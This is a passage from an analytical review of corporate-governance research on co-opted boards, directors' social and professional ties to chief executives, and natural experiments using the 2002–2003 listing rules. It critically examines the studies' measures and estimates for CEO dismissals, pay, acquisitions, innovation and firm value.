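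This last explanation is the easiest to test. If the "independent" label is a poor guide to which directors are willing to object, a better measure of that willingness should be more strongly linked to what boards do. Some researchers have therefore counted directors with social ties to the chief executive as insiders, and others have sorted directors by whether they joined the board before or after the chief executive took office.

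## Studies of directors appointed under the sitting chief executive

Companies disclose when each director joined the board and when the chief executive took office, so anyone can work out which directors were appointed under the current chief executive.

Coles and colleagues measured how common these co-opted directors are and whether they monitor less. They used data from 1996 to 2010 on companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American listed companies.

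### Measuring co-option

Their main measure is a simple fraction:

co-option = directors who joined after the chief executive took office ÷ board size

A second version gives more weight to directors who have served longer, on the assumption that their influence grows with time:

tenure-weighted co-option = years served by co-opted directors ÷ years served by all directors

A third measure counts only the directors who pass the bright-line test and were there first:

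non-co-opted independence = independent directors who joined before the chief executive took office ÷ board size

An invented board of ten, close to the sample average, shows how the measures fit together. Its chief executive took office six years ago.

| | Joined after the chief executive took office | Joined before | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formally independent | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Not independent | 1 | 2 | 3 |
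| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Independence is 0.7 (sample mean 0.69), co-option is 0.5 (sample mean 0.47) and non-co-opted independence is 0.3 (sample mean 0.34). If the co-opted directors have served three years on average and the others seven, tenure-weighted co-option is 15 ÷ 50 = 0.30 (sample mean 0.31).

The company can truthfully report that seven of its ten directors are formally independent, but only three of those seven joined the board before the chief executive took office. Those three would need three more votes to form a majority.

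Now suppose two of those three retire and two formally independent newcomers replace them. Independence stays at 0.7, while co-option rises to 0.7 and non-co-opted independence falls to 0.1. In Coles and colleagues' data, average independence likewise stayed at around 69% however long the chief executive had served, while co-option climbed steadily. This may help explain why Graham and colleagues saw so little erosion when they counted independent directors.

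### Dismissals, pay and investment

To study dismissals, Coles and colleagues estimated an equation much like the one for turnover-performance sensitivity given earlier, with co-option as the factor that might weaken the link:

log odds of dismissal = a + b × return + c × co-option + d × (co-option × return) + other factors

The return is the company's share return over the previous year minus the market's. The other factors include the chief executive's tenure, the size of the company, the share of independent directors and firm fixed effects. The estimate of b was −2.15, so chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs after good returns. The estimate of d was +2.02, so this link almost disappears as co-option approaches 1.

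On a board with average co-option, the sensitivity of chief executive turnover to performance was −1.331. On a board one standard deviation higher, which means about three more co-opted directors out of ten, it was −0.476. When a company's return is 10 percentage points worse, the chief executive's chance of dismissal therefore rises by about 13% of its previous level on the average board, but by only about 5% on the more co-opted one. The share of independent directors did not significantly affect this sensitivity.

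A one-standard-deviation increase in board co-option was also associated with about 7% higher pay for the chief executive, or roughly $345,000 a year. The extra pay doesn't seem to compensate executives for the risk of having more of their wealth tied to the share price, because pay-performance sensitivity was no higher at firms with more co-opted boards and may have been slightly lower.

Capital investment was about 3% higher for each standard deviation increase in co-option. Coles and colleagues could not tell whether the extra spending was wasteful. They cite a study by Pan and colleagues, which found that investors respond less favorably to a chief executive's acquisitions as the executive gains control of the board.

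They then split the directors into the groups in the ten-member example:

| A larger share of the board consists of | Link between returns and dismissal | Pay | Pay-performance sensitivity | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-opted independent directors | Weaker | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Co-opted directors who are not independent | Weaker | No clear link | No clear link | Higher |
| Independent directors who predate the chief executive | Stronger | Lower | Higher (weak evidence) | Lower |

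Coles and colleagues find that co-opted directors, whether independent or not, are associated with higher investment and a weaker link between poor performance and the chief executive's dismissal. Only the independent ones show a link to the chief executive's pay. They conclude that co-opted independent directors account for their overall results, but co-opted directors who are not independent make up only 12% of the average board, so any link between them and pay would be harder to detect. Passing the bright-line test therefore doesn't seem to make a co-opted director a better monitor.

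The bottom row of the table largely repeats the finding in the top row, so it adds little separate evidence that longer-standing independent directors monitor well. The board's overall independence changes little over a chief executive's tenure, so each additional co-opted independent director usually means one fewer who was there before the chief executive. The data are evidence of a difference between the two groups, but we cannot establish from them whether the longer-standing directors monitor well or just less badly than the co-opted ones.

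### A test based on the 2002–2003 listing rules

Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model offers another explanation for the pay result. In that model, a successful chief executive wins both a higher salary and a friendlier board, so pay and co-option would rise together even if co-opted directors were no more generous than other directors. To separate the two explanations, researchers need a change in co-option that the chief executive's success did not cause.

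The 2002–2003 listing rules required companies without an independent majority to find new independent directors, who counted as co-opted if the chief executive was already in office. The rules were meant to strengthen boards, but they therefore also increased co-option. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025), the number of directors who were both independent and co-opted doubled at these companies.

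An ordinary difference-in-differences test on pay would not be enough, because the reforms also changed other things, such as who could sit on the pay committee, that might have affected pay directly. Coles and colleagues therefore compared how strongly pay rose with co-option at companies that already complied with the rules and at those that did not. With invented numbers, their method works like this:

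1. At companies that already complied, moving from no co-option to full co-option goes with 30% higher pay before the rules and 40% higher pay afterwards. The rules didn't force new directors on these companies, so the researchers attribute the extra 10 points to the other reforms.
2. At companies that had to add independent directors, the figure after the rules is 60%. The researchers assume that this reflects only co-option and the other reforms, because the rules brought in the new directors.
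3. Subtracting the 10 points leaves 50% as the effect of co-option itself.

The real estimate for pay was 0.84 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.23 in the ordinary regression. A one-standard-deviation increase in co-option would raise pay by about 30% under the first estimate and 7% under the second. The estimate for dismissals was more than four times as large as in the ordinary regression, but it was significant only at the 10% level. The estimates for investment and pay-performance sensitivity were not significant.

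The much larger estimates may mean that the ordinary regressions greatly understate the effect of co-option, or that the method's assumptions are wrong. At least two of those assumptions are doubtful. One is that the other reforms affected both groups of companies equally. *Antitakeover Statutes and Internal Corporate Governance* (2016) cites a study by Guo, Lach and Mobbs which found that, compared with the others, companies without an independent majority responded by adding takeover defenses, giving their officers and directors more legal protection and reducing their debts. Those changes could have made chief executives more secure regardless of the board's co-option.

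The method also attributes co-option at these companies to the rules throughout 2002–2010. But by the later years, many of their directors must have joined for ordinary reasons, including the chief executive's success.

### Which departures count as dismissals

Coles and colleagues counted every chief executive's departure before age 60 as forced. The rule therefore includes one who leaves at 55 for a better job and misses one whom the board fires at 62. They acknowledge that the rule is approximate, and note that it gives a forced departure rate of 2.5% a year, between the 1.9% and 3.0% in two other studies. But a similar rate doesn't mean that the rule classifies individual departures correctly.

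Mistakes that vary with co-option are a greater danger than random ones, which would mostly add noise to the results. Chief executives with heavily co-opted boards have usually served for longer, so more of them may be rich enough to retire at 58 by choice. Such departures have little to do with poor returns, so counting them as dismissals would make co-opted boards look less responsive to poor returns.

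The sample for the dismissal test is also small. Companies with no dismissals provide no information about dismissal in a regression with firm fixed effects, so only 2,152 of nearly 19,000 observations remained. Coles and colleagues reran the test with industry fixed effects, which let them keep far more companies, and reported very similar results.

The estimate of c, the direct link between co-option and departures, is a more awkward problem. It was +3.82, which means that for a company whose shares match the market, one standard deviation more co-option more than triples the odds that the chief executive leaves before 60. The estimated chance of such a departure is higher with the more co-opted board even when the shares trail the market by 100 percentage points. The estimates therefore show only that departures are less closely related to returns when more of the board is co-opted, not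 that a chief executive with a co-opted board is less likely to lose the job after a bad year.

Even that depends on how one measures the relation. Suppose the chance of departure is 2.5% on the average board. The same estimates then put it at about 8% on a board with three more co-opted directors out of ten. If the return is 10 percentage points worse, the chance rises by about 0.3 percentage points on the average board and 0.4 on the more co-opted one. The more co-opted board's response is smaller only as a proportion of its higher starting chance.

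The high value of c probably has more to do with timing than with boards. Co-option tends to be highest when a chief executive leaves, and the successor starts with few co-opted directors or none. Comparing a company with itself over time will therefore associate high co-option with departures. This may not explain the weaker link with returns, but it is a reason not to rely on the two-thirds fall to measure how much protection co-option gives.

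### Co-option or long service?

Co-option rises with a chief executive's tenure, so its apparent effects could be effects of tenure. A long-serving chief executive may have gained power in other ways. The board also knows more about their ability, which makes a single bad year less informative. A loss of 20% after nine years of 10% returns brings a chief executive's average annual return down to 7%, while the same loss after only one year at 10% brings it down to −5%. Even a conscientious board with no co-opted directors might therefore dismiss the newcomer and keep the veteran.

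Coles and colleagues give three replies. One is that all their regressions already control for tenure. For dismissals, this is weaker than it sounds, because the main regression lets tenure affect the chance of departure but not how much returns influence that chance, which is what the objection is about.

They also replaced co-option with the part of it that the chief executive's tenure does not predict. If boards are typically 45% co-opted when the chief executive has served six years, a board that is 60% co-opted at that point scores +0.15. The link with pay was almost unchanged. For dismissals, the estimate kept its sign but was significant only at the 10% level, and it lost significance when the model also let other features of governance alter the influence of returns on dismissals (p = 0.195). The results were more robust with the tenure-weighted version of co-option.

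Finally, they removed co-option from the regressions and kept only tenure. Tenure had no effect on pay or investment, which suggests that the co-option results for those outcomes don't just reflect long service. But tenure alone did weaken the link between returns and dismissal, as the objection predicts. The objection therefore weakens the evidence on dismissals much more than the evidence on pay, even though dismissal is the more direct test of monitoring.

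Inexperience could be another explanation, since co-opted directors are newer to the board and may be slower to act. But Coles and colleagues found similar results after controlling for directors' average time on the board, and this average had no effect of its own on how closely dismissals followed returns.

The results for co-option changed little after controlling for whether the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or the company had no such committee, so co-option doesn't merely reflect a formal role in nominations. The share of companies in either situation fell from 54% in 1998 to 1.9% in 2010.

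Still, the date of appointment is a crude guide to loyalty. A critic forced onto the board by a hostile shareholder counts as co-opted, while an old friend of the chief executive who joined a year before the chief executive was promoted does not. These errors probably make the difference between loyal and skeptical directors look smaller than it is.

### Clawbacks, takeover defenses and acquisitions

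Other researchers have since applied the measure to many more decisions. Hasan and Miah reviewed 30 articles on co-option and found mixed results. Only 17 of the articles addressed endogeneity, and 70% covered the United States. The review contains fewer than 30 independent tests, because a few of the articles aren't about company boards (one is about local elites in Sierra Leone) and many of the rest examine the same large American companies over overlapping years. One exception is an Australian study of retirement funds, which found that only independent directors who were not co-opted were associated with better performance and lower fees.

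Clawback policies provide a fairly direct test of deference. They let a company recover pay from its executives, usually after it restates its accounts. Huang, Lim and Ng (2019), in *Not clawing the hand that feeds you*, studied companies that voluntarily adopted one between 2007 and 2013. A company with one standard deviation more co-option was about 12 percentage points less likely to have a clawback. The regressions compared each company with itself over time and controlled for the chief executive's tenure and for changes of chief executive.

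Two further results fit the idea that loyalty explains the link. The link was stronger when at least one co-opted director sat on the pay committee, which normally handles such policies. It was also stronger at companies that had recently restated their accounts, where a clawback was more likely to cost someone money. Huang and colleagues also found that long-serving chief executives were less likely to face a clawback partly because their boards were more co-opted. Tenure and co-option are therefore compatible explanations here, since co-option is one way that long-serving chief executives gain power.

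Companies rarely use these policies, however. Huang and colleagues cite a study of 242 companies that restated their accounts after adopting a clawback, only three of which recovered any pay. Another study found that just 5% of policies require directors to recover excess pay. So the co-opted boards were avoiding a policy that would seldom have hurt the chief executive. That limits the harm to shareholders, but it suggests some directors were reluctant to take even a mostly symbolic step against the chief executive.

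Research on takeover defenses is less helpful because the findings conflict. These defenses, such as letting shareholders replace only a third of the board each year, make it harder for an outsider to buy the company and remove its management. Lee, Kim and Lee (*Substitutes or complements?*, 2021) found that companies with more co-opted boards adopt fewer defenses. They suggest that a chief executive with a friendly board needs less protection from other sources. Miah, Hasan and colleagues (*Co-opted Boards and Anti-Takeover Provisions in US Firms*, 2026) found that such companies adopt more defenses, and argue that friendly boards help chief executives protect themselves.

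Miah and colleagues used 5,585 yearly observations from 2012 to 2022. In their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they report that the link holds whether or not the co-opted directors are independent, and that it is stronger where executives earn more than is usual in their industry. The size of the effect is unclear. They put the gap between companies with and without co-opted boards at 0.8%, which is less than a tenth of one defense for a company that has ten. But they also report that a 1% rise in co-option is associated with a 1.4% rise in the index of defenses, which is hard to reconcile with such a small gap.

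Weak monitoring could lead to either result, depending on whether chief executives treat a friendly board as a replacement for other defenses or as a way to get them. Neither finding is therefore strong evidence about whether co-opted directors monitor.

Acquisitions are a better test, because investors react quickly to each deal. In *Co-opted boards and bidder performance* (2025), Shams, Luong and Ovi examined 8,939 deals that American companies announced between 1999 and 2019. Over the three days around the announcement, the average buyer's shares beat the market by 0.2%. A fully co-opted board was associated with a return 0.71 percentage points lower than a board with no co-opted directors. An increase in co-option of one standard deviation, or 0.35, corresponds to a fall of about 0.25 points, enough to turn the average gain into a small loss. The article gives this fall as 0.04 points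 because it multiplies by the standard deviation of returns rather than that of co-option. The share of independent directors had no significant link with the market's reaction.

These regressions compared companies within the same industry and year, not each company with itself. A company with a dominant founder may both have a co-opted board and tend to make expensive deals, and the study can't fully separate the two. To address endogeneity, the study used each company's co-option in its earliest year to predict its later co-option. That helps if recent deals influence who joins the board, but not if a lasting trait of the company explains both.

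Shams and colleagues also report that companies with more co-opted boards pay higher premiums, finish their deals faster and are less likely to complete them. Paying a higher premium for the same target clearly costs shareholders money, but the other two findings are ambiguous. A board may finish quickly because it is careless or because it is well organized, and abandoning a deal that investors dislike can be good monitoring. The link between co-option and poor returns was weaker at companies where large institutional investors held more of the shares, which suggests that outside scrutiny can partly make up for a friendly board.

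Recent studies have applied the measure to a wider range of outcomes. *Co-opted boards and the obfuscation of financial reports* (Tunyi, Hussain and colleagues, 2024) links co-option to annual reports that are harder to read, and *Co-Opted Directors and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) links it to weaker social and environmental performance. These studies don't resolve the doubts about the original dismissal test.

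### Co-opted boards and innovation

Not every study finds that co-option does harm. Nguyen, Vu and Yin (2021), in *The bright side of co-opted boards*, studied patents held by 1,709 American companies from 1996 to 2009, nearly the same period that Coles and colleagues covered. At a typical company, one more co-opted director was associated with 0.19 more patents a year. The patents also attracted more citations, so companies were not just filing more trivial ones.

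The finding for co-opted directors as a whole changed with the details of the test. It was robust only for those who were formally independent, the group that Coles and colleagues identified as weak monitors.

Nguyen and colleagues draw on economic theory about how to reward innovation. Research projects often fail for reasons unrelated to the manager's ability, so a chief executive who expects to lose the job after one failure will avoid them, even when they are worth trying. A good contract for an innovative company therefore tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. On this view, a weak link between returns and dismissal may be part of a sensible contract.

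The evidence fits the tolerance half of that bargain better than the reward half. Nguyen and colleagues found that pay, too, was less sensitive to performance at companies with more co-opted independent directors. Boards that were encouraging long-term success would presumably reward it eventually. Yearly data may miss rewards that arrive much later, but a merely lenient board would produce the same pattern.

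Other results on innovation are mixed. *Friendly Boards and Innovation* reports more patents and higher company value at companies whose directors have social connections with the chief executive. Coles and colleagues mention preliminary tests in which Tobin's q rose with co-option at companies that depend heavily on research or specialized knowledge, but they held back the details until they had a firmer basis. Hasan and Miah, however, list a 2019 study that links co-option to overinvestment in inefficient research projects.

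Nguyen and colleagues agree that co-opted directors are less likely to punish poor results, but argue that shareholders can gain from this leniency. So even if the innovation finding is right, it doesn't show that these directors monitor well. The argument for leniency is most persuasive when a failed project costs the company little more than the money it put in. It is much weaker when the chief executive's mistakes could bring down the company or injure people outside it.

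## Studies of social and professional ties to the chief executive

A director's appointment date shows who was chief executive at the time, but not whether the two already knew each other. Some researchers have therefore searched directors' biographies for ties to the chief executive, such as a shared university, employer or charity.

### Shared background and pay

Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, studied the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies by revenue, from 1996 to 2005. They compared directors with the chief executive on five points:

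- university (both went to the same one and were born within three years of each other)
- military service
- place of birth (the same region of the United States, such as the Midwest, or the same foreign country)
- academic discipline
- industry

They called a director socially dependent if he or she had at least two ties to the chief executive. Tung explains that one of these ties can come through another director, with whom the director and the chief executive must each share two characteristics.

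A board passed the stricter test if a majority of its members were both formally independent and not socially dependent. Formally independent directors held a majority on 87% of the boards, but only 62% passed the stricter test. *It pays to have friends* gives the example of the drug distributor Cardinal Health, whose board failed. In 2000, ten of its 13 directors were formally independent. One of the ten came from the chief executive's hometown, had attended the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job. Another had studied the same subject at the same university. Three more had other informal ties, so only five of the 13 directors met both conditions.

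Boards with a formally independent majority did not pay their chief executives significantly less than other boards did. Boards that passed the stricter test paid $3.3 million less a year, about a quarter of the average pay of $12.8 million.

Hwang and Kim also estimated how much extra pay chief executives received because their boards were socially dependent, and found that companies with more of this extra pay later earned lower profits. They checked this because a chief executive with an unusually difficult job might need both higher pay and a board that is easy to work with. If the extra pay had bought better management, one would expect higher profits.

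The findings on dismissal are weaker. Tung reports that the probability of a chief executive leaving was 3.7% lower when the board was socially dependent. The link between departures and poor results is more telling. The abstract of *It pays to have friends* reports that this link was closer under socially independent boards, but Tung describes the difference as not statistically significant. The evidence on pay is again firmer. When the share price fell by 20%, the chief executive's pay fell by 10.2% less under a socially dependent board.

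The evidence on dismissal is clearer one level down, where the chief executive monitors the managers of company divisions. *Protecting Your Friends* examines these managers, whose divisions' results appear separately in company accounts. Managers with a school, work or social tie to the chief executive were about 40% less likely to leave in a way that looked involuntary. Poor divisional results strongly predicted the departure of managers without such ties, but not of those with them. Directors may behave differently, since they decide as a group and shareholders can see what they do.

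### Whether shared background means acquaintance

Two people who were born in the South and studied economics may never have met. Some invented figures show how often strangers could meet the two-tie threshold by chance. Suppose that a director and a chief executive who don't know each other have a 1% chance of sharing a university, 10% of both having served in the military, 25% of sharing a region, 20% a discipline and 15% an industry. If these are unrelated,

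chance of no ties = 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.85 ≈ 45%

The chance of exactly one tie is about 40%, and the chance of two or more is about 15%. On a board with ten formally independent directors, one or two would therefore count as socially dependent on a chief executive they don't know. The real figure could well be higher, because companies often recruit directors from their own industry.

Hwang and Kim's argument doesn't strictly require a director and the chief executive to have met. It relies on research on homophily, the tendency to feel at ease with people like oneself, which could be enough to make a director give the chief executive the benefit of the doubt. But if similarity is enough, the fall from 87% to 62% in the share of boards counted as independent measures how many boards resemble their chief executive, and "friends" in the paper's title is too strong a word for what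 the study found.

If friendship itself affects pay, counting strangers as friends should make the difference between the two kinds of board look smaller than it is, and the real effect would be larger than $3.3 million. This assumes that the strangers are otherwise like the other directors. A director who shares the chief executive's discipline and industry probably also knows more about the business, and companies that need such directors may pay differently for other reasons.

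The effect of social ties is also hard to separate from that of co-option. Socially linked directors became more common the longer a new chief executive stayed, which Hwang and Kim take as a sign that chief executives choose people like themselves. Social ties and co-option therefore tend to rise together. Tung points out that Hwang and Kim's study did not control for the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, a share that earlier research had linked to higher pay. Some of the $3.3 million may thus be the co-option effect that Coles and colleagues later measured.

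Tung doubts that these ties could be written into a rule. A checklist that included a shared region or discipline would disqualify huge numbers of people and still leave out other common experiences, such as a shared religion. He suggests relying more on judges to examine the facts of each case, as the Delaware court did with Oracle.

### Ties through work, schools and clubs

Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, deliberately measured shared experiences rather than shared backgrounds. Their data cover 2,083 companies in the S&P 1500 and 20,189 directors from 2000 to 2007. They counted four kinds of network tie:

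| Tie | What counts | Directors with this tie in an average year |
|---|---|---|
| Current employment | Both serve at the same outside company, usually on its board | 1.3% |
| Past employment | Both used to serve at the same other company | 9.2% |
| Education | Both attended the same school and graduated within a year of each other | 0.5% |
| Other activities | Both are officers or directors of the same club, charity or association | 7.4% |

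Their index adds these up, so a director can score from 0 to 4. About 16% of directors had at least one tie to the chief executive.

Shared roles in clubs and charities are much better evidence of acquaintance than a shared birthplace. Two people who help run the same orchestra probably attend the same meetings. Some guesswork remains because the dates of many of these roles are missing, and Fracassi and Tate counted a tie even when they could not confirm that the two people had served at the same time.

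Fracassi and Tate's *Internet Appendix for External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (2012) reports that 56% of the directors of the bank Citi had a tie to its chief executive, Sanford Weill, in 2001. Weill chaired Carnegie Hall, where six Citi directors, three of them formally independent, were trustees or officers. He also sat on the boards of AT&T and United Technologies, whose chief executives were independent directors of Citi.

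The bright-line test does little to exclude directors with ties to the chief executive. In the sample, 69% of connected directors were formally independent, compared with 79% of unconnected ones. The 2002–2003 listing rules made little difference. Formal independence rose from 2000 to 2007, but the share of independent directors with ties to the chief executive stayed roughly constant.

Companies with more powerful chief executives were more likely to appoint directors with ties to them. Fracassi and Tate measured power mainly by counting six provisions that protect management from shareholders, such as takeover defenses. Among about 4,500 new outside directors, a one-standard-deviation increase in this count went with 18% more ties to the chief executive. The link was weaker when they measured power by whether the chief executive was also chair and president, and not significant when they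 measured it by the chief executive's tenure.

Chief executives might recommend acquaintances simply because they know these people are good. Fracassi and Tate found the same pattern when they looked only at ties through clubs and charities, where a chief executive should find it harder to judge business ability than at work. This is limited evidence against that explanation, because they counted only people who helped to run the club or charity, and sitting on a charity's board is quite similar to sitting on a company's.

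### Counting connected directors as insiders

Studies usually find no link between formal independence and Tobin's q, and Fracassi and Tate found none either. They then left anyone with a tie to the chief executive out of the count of independent directors and repeated the test.

Whether a study counts directors with ties to the chief executive as independent could reverse its conclusion, as two hypothetical companies show. Ash has six formally independent directors, none with ties to the chief executive. Oak has eight, three of whom have ties. Oak's board is more independent on the official count, but excluding the directors with ties leaves Oak with five and Ash with six. If Ash has the higher Tobin's q, independence looks harmful when directors with ties are counted and useful when they are excluded.

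Fracassi and Tate found that one more formally independent director was associated with a Tobin's q about 0.8% higher, but this difference was not statistically significant. One more independent director without ties to the chief executive was associated with a q about 1.1% higher, a statistically significant difference. When they included both the number of independent directors and the share of them with ties in the same regression, a 10-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with a q about 1% lower.

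This result gives some support to the idea that earlier studies found nothing because they measured the wrong kind of independence. But the gain is small, and the result is a correlation. A weak company might be more inclined to turn to people its chief executive knows, which is why Fracassi and Tate consider the result suggestive but hard to interpret.

### Directors' deaths and retirements

To get closer to cause and effect, Fracassi and Tate looked at what happened when a tie ended because an independent director died or retired after reaching the company's mandatory retirement age. Such departures should have little to do with the company.

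The director had a tie to the chief executive in 151 of these departures (17 deaths and 134 retirements) and no tie in the other 816. The second group shows how a company's value normally changes after an older director leaves, so the difference between the groups is the estimated effect of the tie.

Over the two years before and after the event, q rose by about 11% when a connected director left and by about 3% when an unconnected one did. The difference of roughly 7% was significant at the 10% level. It was similar over a longer period and a shorter one, and over the shorter period it was significant at the 5% level.

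The comparison depends heavily on retirements, which companies can delay, and some directors do stay past the official retirement age. A chief executive in trouble might persuade a friend on the board to stay until things improve. The company's value would then rise after the friend left, even if the friend had done no harm. Fracassi and Tate found no general link between a company's performance and its directors' retirements, but they checked this for all directors, not just those with ties to the chief executive.

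The timing of a death is much harder to choose. When only deaths were counted, the difference was about 6%, close to the main estimate, but with only 17 connected directors it was not statistically significant (p = 0.125). Firm value had also begun to rise slightly in the year before connected directors left. Fracassi and Tate attribute this to imprecise dating, since a director who dies in January may have been too ill to take part for much of the previous year.

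They also compared companies that lost a connected director with similar companies in the same industry and year that did not. The estimated gain was between 5% and 8%. The two methods' results agree, which is reassuring, but both methods use the same 151 departures, so a problem with the retirements would affect both.

Fracassi and Tate still found a gain when they repeated the test without ties formed through clubs and charities. The gain came mainly from directors who had worked with the chief executive elsewhere.

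### Acquisitions by companies with connected boards

If connected directors monitor less, their companies should make more bad acquisitions. Fracassi and Tate found that a company was more likely to make an acquisition when more of its independent directors had ties to the chief executive. This association was stronger when those directors sat on the executive committee, which considers large investments.

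More acquisitions would be welcome if they were good ones, so the researchers also measured how the buyer's shares moved, relative to the market, over the three days around 601 large bids. They divided buyers by the share of independent directors with ties, and by how many provisions in the company's charter or state law limited shareholders' rights:

| Buyers | More connected boards | Less connected boards | Difference |
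|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.81% | +0.15% | −0.96 points (significant at 10%) |
| Weak shareholder rights | −1.34% | +0.23% | −1.57 points (significant at 5%) |
| Strong shareholder rights | −0.21% | +0.08% | −0.29 points (not significant) |

The average bid by a company with a more connected board cost its shareholders $473 million, $354 million more than the average bid by other companies. The shares did not recover later.

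The largest companies dominate these dollar averages. Buyers with less connected boards lost $119 million on average even though their shares rose slightly in the average bid, which can happen only if a few very large companies lost a great deal. The percentages are a better guide to what an ordinary company might lose.

Fracassi and Tate estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in connected directors lowers the value of the median company by $499 million, and say that a single bad acquisition, with a loss of $473 million, would account for nearly all of this. But the median company's assets had a market value of only about $3.7 billion. An acquisition that lost 0.81% of that would lose $30 million, so it would take about 17 such acquisitions to lose $499 million. Either connected directors do most of their harm in some other way or the $499 million estimate is too high.

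### Information and advice

Adams and Ferreira's model predicts that a chief executive will tell a friendly board more. The Chinese University of Hong Kong describes a study that tested this using directors' trades in their own companies' shares. Independent directors with social ties to senior executives had more private information about the company and made significantly more money when they sold its shares. Information therefore does pass through these ties, but shareholders may not gain from it, because a director who sells before the price falls has used the information for personal benefit.

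*Friendly Boards and Innovation* comes closer to showing a benefit for the company. It counts a board as friendly if at least one director shares an educational background or a non-professional activity with the chief executive. Companies with one such outside director produced 7.5% more patents a year than those with none, a difference of about half a patent. They did so for the same research spending, which suggests they chose or managed their projects better.

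Lenient monitoring could also explain the extra patents, and the study can't fully separate its effect from that of good advice. But connected directors were more likely to sit on advisory committees than on monitoring ones, and the link with patents was stronger at large, diversified and research-intensive companies, where advice should be most valuable.

The evidence on committees is ambiguous, however. Fracassi and Tate likewise found that connected directors sit more often on the executive committee and less often on the audit committee. A chief executive who wants either advice on a large project or approval for a bad acquisition would put friends on the executive committee.

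The type of tie may explain part of the disagreement. In *Friendly Boards and Innovation*, ties from a shared former workplace had no significant effect on patents. In Fracassi and Tate's test that excluded ties through clubs and charities, workplace ties accounted for most of the harm. Former colleagues may be rivals as well as friends, which could make a chief executive less candid with them. Hwang and Kim's results don't fit this explanation neatly, though, because most of their five characteristics don't involve a shared employer.

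### Ties to executives below the chief executive

Directors can also get information from executives other than the chief executive. Udi Hoitash and Anahit Mkrtchyan summarize their study of American companies from 2001 to 2015 in *Directors' Ties to Non-CEO Executives*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They counted a tie if a director and one of these executives had worked together at another company or were serving together on another company's board. About 24% of companies had at least one such tie.

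Boards with a social or professional tie to the chief executive were more likely to dismiss the chief executive for poor performance. Their companies made fewer acquisitions that caused large losses and more that brought large gains. Companies where a director had a tie to the chief financial officer were less likely to restate their accounts. The benefits were greater at companies that outsiders find hard to understand.

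These results fit Adams and Ferreira's argument that a tough board works best when it doesn't depend on the chief executive for information. A director who knows the head of a division can check the chief executive's account of a failing product. Because that tie doesn't leave the director obliged to the chief executive, the director also has less reason to keep quiet about what they learn.

But Hoitash and Mkrtchyan also found that companies with powerful chief executives were less likely to appoint such directors. That fits the idea that chief executives dislike being checked, but it also weakens the evidence, because a board that can appoint directors with their own sources of information may already be strong enough to dismiss a chief executive, even if it learns nothing new from those sources.

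### When ties help and when they harm

Investors' reactions to connected directors seem to depend on the company appointing them. In *Director Appointments*, Cai, Nguyen and Walkling found that when a new director had ties to the existing board, share prices reacted better at complex companies and in competitive industries, where boards most need people who can work together quickly. In an earlier summary of the study, Walkling reported that prices fell when companies with signs of weak governance appointed connected directors.

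*Director Appointments* (Nguyen, 2022) found that professional ties to the sitting chief executive led to lower share returns when the company announced the appointment, and to fewer votes for the director at the next election. The study used deaths among the board's contacts to allow for the possibility that companies choose connected directors for other reasons. Educational and social ties had little effect, which is a further reason to doubt that a shared background matters as much as a working relationship, at least to investors.

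Strong shareholder rights appear to limit the harm. In Fracassi and Tate's acquisition results, connected boards were associated with clear losses only at companies where those rights were weak. In the death-and-retirement test, companies with weak rights gained about 10% after a connected director left, while companies with strong rights gained about 4%, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two gains was not significant either, which weakens the evidence for this pattern. The pattern is still plausible, because a chief executive who could lose the company to a hostile bidder has a reason to avoid bad acquisitions even if the board would approve them.

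*Friendly Boards and Innovation* cites a 2015 study by Schmidt, which found that strong social ties were associated with better acquisitions when the buyer had a particular need for its board's advice. This could be true even if such ties are associated with worse acquisitions on average, because the buyers that benefit may be a minority.

It may also matter whether the directors chose the chief executive or the chief executive chose them. When a board hires a chief executive whom some of its members already know, the chief executive owes the job to the directors, who also have information about the candidate that an interview would not reveal. Zhu found in *Two Essays on Corporate Governance* that chief executives with earlier ties to the board made better acquisitions than other new chief executives and did not start on higher pay. Wang (2023) found in *Board Connections and CEO Successions*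 that boards with ties to possible successors outside the company were more likely to replace the sitting chief executive, especially after poor results.

UNSW BusinessThink's *Boardroom connections* describes research on whether companies do better after hiring an outsider who has previously worked with one of their directors. The article suggests that boards and investors should consider how transparent the market is when they judge such an appointment. One possible reason is that a director's personal knowledge of a candidate adds little if the candidate's record is already public.

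## Natural experiments: new listing rules and sudden deaths

Two kinds of event help researchers get around endogeneity. A new rule can force many companies to change their boards at once, and a director's sudden death changes a single board without warning.

### Independent directors and the cost of information

The 2002–2003 listing rules required much more change from companies with few independent directors than from the others.

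Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used this difference to find out where independent directors help. They reasoned that outsiders can do their job only if they can learn about the company without too much effort. They counted a company as easy to learn about if many professional analysts forecast its earnings and those forecasts were accurate and close to one another.

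As Duchin and colleagues explain in a 2007 draft covering 2,897 American companies, the test had three steps:

1. They identified companies whose audit committee was not fully independent in 2000. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later prohibited this, so these companies (36% of the sample) had to change.
2. They estimated how much more these companies raised their share of independent directors between 2000 and 2005 than the others did. The answer was 11.3 percentage points.
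3. They related only this extra rise to changes in performance, and ignored changes that companies had made for their own reasons.

The extra independent directors had no clear effect on average, but that average combines large positive and large negative effects. The table shows the estimated five-year effect of raising the independent share of the board by 10 percentage points, or one director on a board of ten.

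| Information about the company | Return on assets | Tobin's q | Share return over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to get | +2.9 percentage points | +19% | +88 percentage points |
| Hard to get | −3.9 percentage points | −31% | −69 percentage points |

Duchin and colleagues explain the gains by supposing that some chief executives had kept insiders in control for their own benefit, even though outsiders could have understood the business, and that the rules overrode this choice. The rules did damage where information was scarce, because insiders there may have been the right people to control the board. Gains at some companies would cancel out losses at others, which could explain why studies of independence ratios so often find no effect.

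The direction of these effects is more credible than their size. It is hard to believe that one director in ten could lower q by 31%. Duchin and colleagues also estimated that moving to an independent majority cut return on assets by 17 percentage points at companies that were hard to learn about. That is more than the average company's entire return, which was about 15%.

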